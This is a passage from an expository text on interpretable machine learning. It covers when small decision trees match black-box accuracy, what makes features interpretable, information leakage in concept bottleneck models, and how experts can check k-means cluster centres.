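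Credit data provide a good test of Rudin's position because nobody can predict perfectly who will default. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and could not make any. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reported that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, on 13 of 14 default datasets. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a consistent lead counts against Rudin's claim that progress is impossible, though the lead may be small on each dataset. Even two percentage points of accuracy would mean 2,000 more correct decisions per 100,000 applicants.

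These figures compare black boxes with one another, and a single tree may also lose accuracy relative to boosting. That loss varies too much for one number to be useful. For predicting rearrest, Rudin reports that standard and interpretable methods are about equally accurate, across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime. The loss is much larger on Monk 2, an artificial dataset that Rudin and colleagues use to show the benefit of optimisation. GOSDT's optimised tree, with nine leaves, reached 73.2% accuracy on the test cases, compared with 69.4% for a CART tree with 16 leaves. Always answering "negative" gives 67%. A case in Monk 2 is positive when exactly two of its six features have their first possible value, and negative otherwise, so a program that counts those features gets 100%. A tree can count only by following separate paths, and needs 41 leaves to express this rule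 perfectly.

### Steps and shrinking samples

Trees also have trouble with gradual trends. Suppose two features are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a case is positive if their sum exceeds 1. The boundary is a diagonal, so the tree again has to approximate it with a staircase. The best staircase with four equal steps (eight leaves) misclassifies 6.25% of cases, and the best with 16 equal steps (32 leaves) misclassifies about 1.6%.

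Here, doubling the number of leaves halves the error. If ten features contribute to the sum, the pieces have to be half as wide in nine directions, so halving the error takes roughly 2⁹, or 512, times as many leaves. Logistic regression needs only one weight per feature. A boosted ensemble approximates a slope by adding up the small steps of hundreds of trees.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Suppose the risk of an illness rises evenly from 0 to 100% across the range of one feature, and every value is equally common. A single split in the middle gives 75% accuracy, which is the best possible. But its AUC is only 0.75, because it assigns the same risk to everyone on the same side of the split. Ranking people by the feature itself gives an AUC of 0.83, and a tree with four equal leaves gets 0.81. So a small tree may be good enough for a yes-or-no decision but worse at choosing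 which patients to see first.

The other statistical problem is that every split divides the data, so groups further from the root contain fewer cases, as Babbar and colleagues note. With 1,000 training cases and 32 equal leaves, each leaf has about 31. If 55% of all the cases that would fall in a leaf are positive, a sample of 31 will have a negative majority almost three times in ten, and the leaf will then predict the wrong class. If a feature has the same effect in every group, the tree also has to estimate that effect separately in each branch, whereas an additive model estimates it once from all 1,000 cases.

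The steps in a tree's predictions can also be an advantage. Marton points out that in many tabular datasets, individual features relate directly and independently to the outcome, as when a bank refuses further credit to anyone who already has a loan. A single split captures such a rule exactly, while a smooth curve would only approximate it.

### Why noise narrows the gap

Part of the effect of noise is simple arithmetic. Suppose chance reverses the class of a share ρ of cases, whatever their features. A classifier that was right with probability *a* before the reversals is now right with probability

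*a*(1 − ρ) + (1 − *a*)ρ = ρ + *a*(1 − 2ρ).

The difference in accuracy between any two classifiers is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 30% of class labels reversed (ρ = 0.3), accuracies of 95% and 85% become 68% and 64%, so a ten-point lead falls to four points.

Noise also makes complex models harder to learn, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how this leads people to simpler ones. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a model that fits the training data well is more likely to perform poorly on new cases. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation switches to a simpler type of model. A larger fraction of the models of that type perform almost as well as the best one, so these near-best models are more likely to include an even simpler one.

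To check this, Semenova and colleagues added noise to the class labels in four real datasets. As the noise increased, the gap between performance on the training data and on new cases widened for trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower CART trees. They also confirmed on 19 datasets that a larger fraction of models perform well when the type of model is simpler.

This explains why a readable model often does well on medical or criminal justice data, but it does not guarantee that a small tree will. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) relies on suitable assumptions to show that simple, accurate models exist, and Rudin requires that the simpler type of model can approximate the complex one well enough. An eight-leaf tree cannot approximate a trend across ten features that well. The accuracy gap can also be small without much noise in the data.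 *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of MNIST, a low-noise collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method performs well.

### Images and text

Rudin and colleagues distinguish tabular data, where each feature is meaningful, from raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word carries little meaning on its own. A tree over raw pixels might test whether the pixel in row 40, column 75 is brighter than some threshold. If the camera moves slightly, the result can change even though the object has not. Recognising a chair depends on the arrangement of thousands of pixels, and a readable tree can test only a few.

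Images also lack the noise that narrows the accuracy gap in many tabular datasets. Rudin notes that a picture containing a chair always contains a chair, so models can keep improving until they are nearly perfect. Neural networks have a clear advantage on such data. Rudin and colleagues still reject a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for images, because some networks with interpretable parts, such as learned image prototypes, match black boxes on benchmarks. Those networks learn features from the pixels, but a small tree requires a person, a program or another model to supply features, such as the number of links in an email.

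## What counts as a feature a person can inspect?

A reader learns little from a small tree if its splits test unfamiliar quantities. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates model interpretability, which concerns structure such as a tree's splits and leaves, from variable interpretability, which concerns whether people understand the features in those splits.

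### One split written three ways

Suppose a tree separates patients at a systolic blood pressure of 150 mmHg. The average in the data is 130, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 20.

| Feature | Split | What a reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure in mmHg | Above 150 | Which pressures are normal |
| Standardised blood pressure | Above 1 | Also the average and standard deviation |
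| First principal component | Above 1 | Also the weight of every feature in it |

The first two rows describe the same split. Standardising subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, and (150 − 130)/20 = 1, so the same patients go each way. A doctor who doesn't know the average and standard deviation can't tell whether 1 is dangerous. Standardising helps some other methods, but a tree gains nothing from it because its splits depend only on the order of the values. Developers can therefore keep the original unit.

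A principal component is a weighted sum of features, with the weights chosen so that the sum captures as much of the variation among cases as possible. If blood pressure and body weight tend to rise together, the first component is 0.71 × standardised pressure + 0.71 × standardised body weight. Suppose a tree splits on this component. A patient with a pressure of 155 and average body weight scores 0.89, below the split's threshold, while a patient with average pressure and a body weight two standard deviations above average scores 1.42, above it. Because the split depends on both features, changing the units cannot turn it into a statement about blood pressure alone.

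Bearth and colleagues met a similar problem in data on about 64,000 unemployed people in Switzerland. They grew trees that assign people to training courses by age, past earnings and whether they have a degree. To make the assignments depend less on gender and nationality, they replaced each value with the person's rank within a group, such as Swiss women. A threshold of 0.33 then no longer referred to years or francs, and they classed the tree as not interpretable. They then converted the thresholds back, so that 0.33 became one level of earnings for Swiss women and another for foreign men, and classed this version as interpretable. Under both versions, people were expected to work for about 17.9 of the following 31 months.

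Calling a rank "not interpretable" seems harsh, since many parents read percentiles on their children's growth charts. The conversion also complicates the structure. The reader now has a separate tree for each of four groups, and where many people share the threshold value, the tree splits them randomly between the branches.

### Properties that readers need

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) propose a more detailed list of feature properties, based on projects in five fields. They also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 offered any definition, and only one measured interpretability by testing users.

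| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The reader knows the words and codes | "Age", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing is natural to the reader | "Gender: male", not "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | The reader can reason about the quantity | Age, but usually not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to expect a link with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
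| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into a familiar idea | A student's "participation" |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | Average pulse, shown with the original signal |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it | Total miles travelled per year |

"Simulatable" here describes a single feature, whereas Lipton used the word for a whole model. The feature "test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it could mean either a trend or the difference between the latest grade and the average.

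Developers need to see features in the form the program uses, so they can find faults and improve accuracy. People who use a model to make decisions often have different needs. Zytek and colleagues worked with child welfare staff who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. Their model was a regression with more than 400 features, not a tree, but most of the confusion and distrust came from features such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The staff wanted features that were worded naturally and had a plausible connection with risk.

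Six clinicians who tested a model of complications after heart surgery found some averages harder to interpret than the original signals. Security analysts preferred the log entries behind a warning, because they had to investigate the internet domains listed there. Satellite operators wanted to know which values were real measurements and which a program had filled in.

Making features more convenient can also hide information. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". Restricting a model to features that already seem meaningful also prevents people from discovering unexpected patterns. Developers of trees should create any convenient feature, such as an age group, before training. If they add it only to the printed version, the printed rules won't exactly match the ones the computer applies.

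### Readable but misleading features

In the child welfare project, one feature recorded that two parents had no date of birth on file, and the model treated this as a sign of much lower risk. An expert couldn't imagine why a missing date would protect a child. Perhaps staff leave the field blank when a family has had little contact with the agency, in which case the feature reflects the agency's record-keeping rather than the child's safety. Although the feature is clearly worded, a reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

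Medical records contain many features of this kind because they record what doctors did as well as how patients were. Imagine a hospital where doctors order a certain blood test only for patients who look very ill. They test 200 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those die, compared with 16 of the other 800. The split "Did the patient have the test?" separates a 20% risk of death from a 2% risk, because whether a patient was tested reflects how ill the doctors thought they were. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the tree will put every patient in the high-risk leaf, although their overall death rate is only 5.6%.

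Treatment can make a dangerous condition look safe. If doctors send everyone with a certain heart condition straight to intensive care, those patients may survive more often than average, so a tree may put them in a low-risk leaf. If a hospital then sent such patients home because of the tree's prediction, they would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Deleting a sensitive feature may not remove its influence, because other features can act as proxies, meaning they stand in for it. Bearth and colleagues measured how strongly course assignments depended on gender and nationality, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). A tree that used both attributes scored 0.459. Without them the score was still 0.266, because age, earnings and degrees differ between the groups. Replacing those features with ranks within each group reduced it to 0.089. When Bearth and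 colleagues counted only employment in later months, deleting gender and nationality made the assignments depend on them more.

### Concept scores from a neural network

In a concept bottleneck model for images, a neural network scores named concepts, such as "curved beak", and a simple model predicts the class from those scores. If the simple model is a tree, a person can read its splits, but the network that produces the scores from pixels is still a black box. Features that a program derives from clusters of cases or learns from image patches should be checked for the same problem.

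A score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that two bird species are equally common and half the birds in each have curved beaks. A network gives these scores for "curved beak":

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Curved beak | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Straight beak | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the score classifies every beak's shape correctly. Beak shape gives no clue to the species, but a tree whose splits all appear to be about beaks identifies every bird's species by splitting this one score at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

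*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses this as *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*), where *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* the network's score and *Y* the class. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the true beak shape gives 0 bits of information about the species and the score gives 1 bit, enough to identify it. A score can also leak information about other concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helped it predict "male".

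*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much species information concept scores contain. CUB is a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the experiment used 112 concepts. Given the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph, the best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. A simple classifier given only a neural network's concept scores identified 72%.

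Saralajew and colleagues then repeated the test with networks that computed each score from a small patch of the image.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the extra information therefore seems to come from parts of the picture outside the patch. The training labels encourage this, because every photograph of a species has the same labels, even if the bird's legs or tail are hidden. A network can recognise the species and infer its concepts without seeing them. The labels match the annotators' judgements of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a concept accuracy of 95.8% may be a sign that the network is doing this.

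Converting the scores to yes or no did not prevent leakage, as the whole-image network's scores still identified about 73% of the birds. Limiting a tree to one threshold per concept would stop the trick in the beak example, but it would not rule out leakage, because 112 yes-or-no answers together can still identify a species.

The human annotations are an imperfect comparison because only one crowd worker marked each photograph and yes-or-no marks lose gradations that a network can detect. So 37.5% isn't a strict limit for scores that reflect only the concepts. The networks also differ in more than patch size, and very small patches make some concepts harder to recognise.

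Saralajew and colleagues got more direct evidence by blurring parts of the photographs given to a concept embedding model, a popular variant that also passes hidden information to the final classifier. Blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered that concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did. But it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A person checking the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

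Small patches don't guarantee that a network uses the right part of the image either. In the 33-pixel network, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the network often used the head to score the body, wings and tail. After training on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Better labels may therefore improve readability more than a simpler classifier on top of the network would.

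Some researchers defend leakage because a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need extra information to be accurate, an argument Saralajew and colleagues cite from Espinosa Zarlenga. This is a fair defence of the model's predictions, but if "curved beak" partly means "looks like species A", a reader will misunderstand a split on that feature, and correcting its score by hand may have unexpected effects.

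*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes scores for leakage, where zero means none. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports values between 0.05 and 0.11 for leakage about the class in three types of concept model, and 0.0017 in a fourth. The fourth scores so low because it predicts the class from the image instead of the concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the prediction depends on the concepts, as it does when they are a tree's only input.

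### Questions for a language model

With a language model, a classifier can use the answers to ordinary questions about a text as features. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, build trees in which every split is a written yes-or-no question. In their example, a language model reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and its answers determine each description's path through the tree to "tuberculosis" or "not tuberculosis".

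The program starts by asking whether a text belongs to the positive class, without defining that class. It measures the Gini impurity of the resulting groups. A language model then compares the correctly and incorrectly sorted texts, suggests what distinguishes them, and rewrites the question. After several rounds, the program keeps the question with the lowest impurity. Grari and colleagues report that these trees match or beat methods that prompt a language model directly.

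A doctor can check an answer to "Is the patient coughing blood?" by reading the description, which is an advantage over an anonymous number. But checking one answer doesn't show how the language model will treat the next borderline description. The wording of the question also matters a lot. A tree with the single split "Does this patient have tuberculosis?" would be readable, but the language model would make the whole diagnosis. Questions about specific statements in the text leave much less of the decision to the language model.

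Other methods need a language model only to build the tree. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025) use no training data in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*. The language model suggests thresholds and estimates the probabilities from which the program calculates Gini impurity. They report that the trees can compete with ones learnt from data.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, combine a language model's knowledge with a few labelled cases. The model receives the names and types of the features and proposes rules such as "age ≥ 20", each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. The program tries the most confident rules first and breaks ties using Gini impurity on the labelled cases. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets and report better accuracy than existing methods when labelled cases are scarce. They also compare it with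 FeatLLM, an earlier method in which a language model constructs features for a linear model.

This approach depends on meaningful feature names. When Qiu and colleagues asked language models to classify cases directly, hiding the feature names and the task description substantially reduced accuracy on the diabetes and spam datasets. Part of the advantage on such well-known public data could come from the models having memorized it, so Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six newer datasets.

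The finished tree uses ordinary features and runs without a language model, so its rules are as easy to inspect as those of any other tree. But in the last step of construction, the language model reviews each path and can change the class at the leaf if it is confident enough. The leaf's class may then contradict the cases that reached it, and the printed rule doesn't show whether the model changed it. Developers could solve this by marking the leaves that the model changed.

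### Checking features against privacy law

Named features also let outsiders check what kinds of personal data a model uses. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) did this for published decision trees. They began with 19,405 article records and used a language model to find abstracts that name a tree's features. This left 596 articles with 1,749 features, including 278 about health, 179 about children and 94 about finances. They then compared the features with passages from thirteen legal frameworks, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the US health privacy law HIPAA.

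The language model found 2,329 pairs in which a law clearly covered a feature. After a human reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 articles, Veskoukis and Kalles reduced the estimate to about 967 pairs to allow for errors. Healthcare accounted for more than half of them.

These figures don't show what share of published trees use regulated data. A feature can be counted several times if several laws cover it, and the search missed features that appear only in the body of an article. Using a regulated feature may also be legal. The search needs meaningful feature names, so it wouldn't work on trees that listed only "x12" or "principal component 1". Even with meaningful names, it would not catch proxies. A search for gender or nationality would find neither in the Swiss tree that used only age, earnings and degrees.

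## What can an expert check from pictures of cluster centres?

Some data come without named features or even classes. Developers can then use clustering, which groups similar cases without labels, and ask an expert what each group represents. The expert usually looks at the cluster centre, the average of the cases in a group, shown as an image, a waveform or a profile of typical values.

### How k-means forms clusters

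The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm follows four steps:

1. Choose *k* starting centres, often *k* random cases.
2. Assign each case to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no case changes cluster.

Suppose six emails contain 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 links, *k* is 2, and the starting centres are 0 and 1. Only the email without links is closer to 0 than to 1. The other five average 6 links, so the centres move to 0 and 6. The emails with one and two links are now closer to 0 and change cluster, which moves the centres to 1 and 9. No email changes cluster in the next round, so the algorithm stops.

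Each round lowers the total squared distance between the cases and their centres until no case moves. The algorithm therefore always stops, but the final grouping is sometimes poor.

A decision tree can use clusters as the classes it predicts. It can also use them to define its features, such as the number of patches in an image that belong to each cluster.

### Clusters as classes

In *Unsupervised machine learning discovers classes in aluminium alloys*, Bhat, Barnard and Birbilis (2023) clustered 1,154 alloys and then trained a tree to predict the clusters. Each alloy had 34 features: 24 element concentrations and ten yes-or-no columns for the type of processing, such as strain hardening. They used iterative label spreading instead of k-means. This method starts from one alloy and repeatedly labels the nearest unlabelled one. A sudden jump in the distance marks a gap between clusters, so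 the user doesn't have to choose *k*. They dropped one group of three alloys as outliers, divided a large cluster into three, and ended with eight classes.

The tree, with a depth of at most eight, scored 0.994 out of 1 in cross-validation. This shows that a tree can reproduce the clusters, but not that they are useful categories, because the tree and the clustering used the same features. To judge what the classes mean, an expert needs their profiles, which list example alloys and the typical processing and composition. Class 5, for instance, consists of strain-hardened alloys with little copper or silicon and usually an appreciable amount of magnesium. A metallurgist can compare that description with known alloys.

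The profiles also show that the classes mainly record how an alloy was processed. The common alloy 6061 appears in three of them, depending on whether the manufacturer annealed it, aged it naturally or aged it artificially. Processing matters so much partly because Bhat and colleagues encoded it in yes-or-no columns and used min–max scaling, which puts each feature on a range from 0 to 1. Two alloys with different processing differ by 1 in two columns, so they are at least √2, or about 1.41, apart. A difference of three percentage points of magnesium adds only 0.5 on its own feature. In *Qluster*, a workflow for clustering health data, Esnault, Rollot and colleagues (2023) recommend giving yes-or-no columns less weight. The classes therefore depend partly on a human choice of scaling, although Bhat and colleagues describe them as data-driven and so less prone to human bias.

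Tensile strength, which was not among the features, gives better evidence that the classes are useful. The alloys stronger than 500 megapascals all belong to classes 2, 3 and 4. A careful reader can also find an apparent mistake in the profiles. The three outliers were the only alloys with both bismuth and a heat treatment called T6, yet the profile of the T6 class lists bismuth as typical.

### Clusters as features

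For images, developers cut each picture into small patches, cluster the patches from all the pictures together, and count how many of each picture's patches fall into each cluster. *From visual words to a visual grammar* (Foncubierta-Rodríguez, Müller and Depeursinge, 2017) describes this approach. The clusters are called "visual words" because their counts describe an image much as word counts describe a text. The same steps work for segments of a signal, such as a heart trace.

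Suppose a microscope slide has 100 patches, with 60 in cluster 1, 35 in cluster 2 and 5 in cluster 3. A tree trained on such counts might split on whether at least 20 patches belong to cluster 2. Without a picture of cluster 2, this split is no more informative to a doctor than "*x*₁₂ ≥ 20". If the picture shows fat cells, the doctor can read the split as "at least 20 patches look like this fatty tissue". When slides differ in size, shares are more reliable than counts, because a large slide has more patches of every kind.

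A neural network usually converts each patch into a list of numbers before clustering, so that patches with similar content lie close together. The cluster centre is then also a list of numbers with no picture of its own, so developers show the real patches nearest to it.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used patch clusters to explain a neural network that predicts deaths from bowel cancer. They formed 200 clusters and measured how much of each cluster appeared in each patient's slides. In two groups of test patients, these 200 features accounted for 73% and 80% of the variation in the network's risk scores. Standard clinical features, such as tumour stage and grade, accounted for 18%. They used the cluster features in a regression, but a decision tree could use them too.

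### What an expert can recognise

An expert can often tell whether a cluster matches a known category. Wulczyn and colleagues chose the ten clusters that best explained the network's scores and showed three pathologists sample patches from each. The cluster most strongly linked to high risk contained small groups of tumour cells next to fat. The amount of this tissue alone predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.66 in one group of test patients and 0.68 in the other, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the whole network.

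An expert can also spot an artefact in a picture, meaning a pattern produced by the equipment or the preparation of a sample. The pathologists described another of the ten clusters as out-of-focus regions that mostly showed low-grade tumour. Patients with more of these patches had lower predicted risk, although the link was not statistically significant in the second group. If a tree split on this feature, its prediction might depend on the scanner's focus, the low-grade tumour or both, and the description alone can't show which. Developers could rescan some slides and check whether the counts change.

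Finally, an expert can notice that two clusters show the same thing. Foncubierta-Rodríguez and colleagues call such clusters synonyms. Synonyms become more common as *k* rises, but if *k* is too small, one cluster mixes several meanings. Synonyms make a tree's rules misleading. Suppose fatty tissue is split between clusters 2 and 7, and a rule in the tree requires at least 15 patches in cluster 2. A slide with ten fatty patches in each cluster fails the test, although it has 20 in total. Merging the clusters solves this, but the developer has to do it before training the tree.

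Sometimes a cluster matches nothing the expert knows. In *Uncovering Hidden Prognostic Patterns in Colorectal Cancer Histology Using Unsupervised Learning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped 23,341 patches of tumour tissue from 493 patients into 30 clusters. They tried numbers of clusters from 5 to 50 and chose the smallest at which the clusters stayed stable from one round of training to the next. One pathologist confirmed that the patches within each cluster looked alike but could not match the clusters to established features of bowel cancer.

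Three of the clusters were associated with survival, including in 2,590 other patients from the same hospital. The clinical model used the extent of the tumour, its spread to lymph nodes and how closely its cells resembled normal tissue. Adding the three clusters raised its AUC in those patients from 0.684 to 0.728. Zhou and colleagues conclude that they found previously unknown patterns. They may be right, but a cluster that one pathologist couldn't recognise could also reflect differences in staining, which they mention as an obstacle to using the model elsewhere.

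Zhou and colleagues' features also have a problem that an expert could not see in any picture of a patch. They recorded only whether each cluster occurred in a patient's slides, not how often. The training patients had about 47 patches each and the later patients about 2,990. If a pattern covers 1% of a tumour and patches are independent, it appears in about 38% of samples of 47 patches (1 − 0.99⁴⁷) but in almost every sample of 2,990. Recording a cluster as present therefore means something different in the two groups, even if the patches look identical.

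### What an average hides

Consider four patients:

| Patient | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Age |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 60 |
| C | 180 | 40 |
| D | 180 | 60 |

If all four patients are in one cluster, the centre has a pressure of 140 and an age of 50. A doctor would see a middle-aged patient with slightly high blood pressure, which describes nobody in the group. Two of the patients have dangerously high pressure and two don't. The average also doesn't show the spread, since four patients with pressures between 138 and 142 could have the same centre.

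With *k* set to 2, the best grouping separates the high pressures from the low ones. Its centres have pressures of 100 and 180, and the total squared distance is 400. But if k-means starts with patients A and B as the centres, C joins A and D joins B, because each pair is the same age. Both centres then have a pressure of 140, and the total squared distance is 6,400. The algorithm stops there, because every patient is already in the cluster with the nearest centre.

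Two of the six possible pairs of starting patients lead to the poor grouping. A variant called k-means++, which Esnault and colleagues describe, makes this less likely by favouring starting cases that are far apart. In this example it lowers the chance from a third to about 3%. Developers can also run k-means from many starts and keep the grouping with the lowest total.

The best grouping also depends on the units. If someone records age in months, the ages differ by 240 and the pressures still by only 80, so the best grouping is now by age, and both centres again have a pressure of 140. Distances depend on units, unlike a tree's splits, so developers usually standardise features before clustering. In this example, standardising makes the groupings by age and by pressure equally good, and which one the clustering produces depends on the starting cases. An expert who sees only the final centres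 can't know that the other grouping was just as good.

*Integrating clinicians, knowledge and data* (Gibert, García-Alonso and Salvador-Carulla, 2010) ran into the same problem with averages when grouping 306 people with schizophrenia by how much they depended on others. The clustering method was guided by expert rules, starting with only two, for severely ill patients and for those in good condition. Experts then read a chart for each class that showed the distribution of every important feature.

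One class made no sense to the experts because its patients were highly dependent but seemed to need only a moderate amount of care from their families. The researchers looked at the patients in this class and found that some lived in institutions and needed very little family care, while others lived in the community and needed a great deal. They added a rule to identify the institutionalised patients and repeated the clustering. After five rounds they had five classes, all of which made clinical sense except perhaps one made up of patients with missing information.

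### When the average is a blur

Averaging also blurs shapes that don't line up. Suppose two signal segments each contain a single spike of height 1, one step apart. Their average has two neighbouring values of 0.5, a lower and wider bump that neither segment contains. Averaged images blur in the same way if an object appears in slightly different positions.

Signals are especially vulnerable because developers often cut them with a sliding window, which takes steps 1 to 100, then 2 to 101, and so on. In *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025) clustered windows from 10,590 daily prices of Apple shares, using a logarithmic scale, 100-day windows and ten clusters. All ten centres were nearly flat lines at different price levels, with no typical rises or falls. They also joined 30 artificial signals of three distinctive shapes end to end and clustered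 the windows. The centres were close to sine waves, which none of the original signals resembled.

This is partly because the average of all the windows is nearly a flat line, since each position in the window passes over almost the whole signal. The average of the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, must be the same line. With two equally large clusters, a bump in one centre therefore requires a matching dip in the other, even if the signal never dips.

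Lin and Keogh (2004), in *Finding or Not Finding Rules in Time Series*, called clusters of such segments "essentially random". Alexeev and colleagues can predict the form of the centres in several cases, but this doesn't help an expert learn about the signal. When the window covers a large part of the signal, the clusters are often consecutive stretches of time. A tree that appears to split on a waveform might then be splitting on whether a segment comes early or late in the signal. Cutting segments at a recognisable event, such as the peak of each heartbeat, should reduce the problem because it lines up the shapes.

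### How to check a cluster

An expert should therefore see more than the centre.

| Shown with the centre | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The most central real case | Whether anything resembles the average |
| Random members from different patients | Whether the rest of the cluster looks similar |
| Members almost as close to another centre | Where one cluster ends and the next begins |
| The range and distribution of each feature | Separate groups behind one average |

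Some algorithms, called k-medoids, use a real case as the centre from the start. They choose the case with the smallest total distance to the others in its cluster. This prevents impossible averages, but the centre can still misrepresent many of the cases. If a cluster has pressures of 100, 100, 180 and 180, the central case has a pressure of either 100 or 180 and so misrepresents half the group. A chart of the four values would show the problem.

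Borderline members matter because a representative case defines the boundary of its cluster only implicitly, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Clustering*. If two centres are at pressures of 100 and 180, the boundary is at 140, which neither picture shows. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) calls cases that the chosen examples represent badly "criticisms". An expert who sees some of these can reject a cluster name that fits only the centre.

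Several experts should name the clusters independently, without knowing what the tree predicts from them. A pathologist who knows that cluster 7 predicts an early death may be more inclined to see aggressive tumour in it. Developers can then measure how well the experts agree. The percentage of matching answers can mislead, because some answers match by chance. If two experts each call 90% of clusters tissue and 10% artefacts, they would agree on 82% even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

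κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Agreement between clusters and experts can be low because the experts missed a group. Gibert and colleagues compared their classes of patients with those of a separate expert panel and got a kappa of 0.12. The panel had overlooked people who lived alone and could manage everyday tasks but had serious behavioural problems, often missed appointments and relied on emergency services, in some cases up to 50 times a week. When the experts saw this class, they all agreed that it was important. Kappa rose to 0.58 after the panel added it, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the panel had by then seen the clustering results.

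A harder test is whether people can recognise a cluster in new material. Annotators in the study by Wulczyn and colleagues identified the pattern of tumour cells next to fat with an accuracy of 87.0% to 95.5%. This is stronger evidence that a feature has a visible meaning than a name agreed on after seeing ten examples. Developers should also repeat the clustering from different starts and on different samples of patients, because a cluster's name is of little use if the cluster disappears.

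### Do the pictures help people find errors?

No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether pictures of cluster centres help experts find a model's errors. The closest study is *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), which showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. A model had to detect objects in these photographs, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and broccoli. Two clustering programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, had grouped images on which the model often failed, and a third set of groups contained random errors. The students didn't know which method had produced each group. They saw 20 images from each group and described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on.

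Johnson and colleagues then checked the descriptions on other matching images. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
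| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Clustering can therefore help people find errors, but the students saw many members of each group rather than its centre, and they were not experts in a field such as pathology.

The study also suggests that clusters can look convincing and still mislead. For example, a group may consist mostly of snowy scenes on which the model failed, although the model does well on most other snowy scenes. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two programs' groups. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the programs' groups.

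Some evidence suggests that people dislike central cases as explanations when the data are tables of ordinary features. In *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, Ofek and Somech (2024) asked 12 people with experience or training in data analysis to rate explanations of clusters from 1 to 7. The case nearest the centre averaged 1.7, rules from a decision tree 3.42, and rules from Ofek and Somech's own program 5.92. The rules came with figures for how many members they covered and how often they were wrong, which may have raised their ratings. Participants also saw a two-dimensional plot of the clusters, but the central cases were shown as rows of data, not pictures. The study did not test whether the explanations participants preferred helped them notice mistakes.

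## What is lost when a tree replaces assignment to the nearest centre?

K-means puts each case in the cluster with the nearest centre. That distance depends on every feature, so even an expert who has checked the centres may be unable to explain why a case belongs to one cluster and not another. A decision tree with one leaf per cluster gives a short rule instead. For *k* clusters it has *k* − 1 splits, so no path tests more than *k* − 1 features, however many the data contain. But the tree often can't reproduce the clusters exactly, so some cases end up in a different cluster.

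### Six emails and one split

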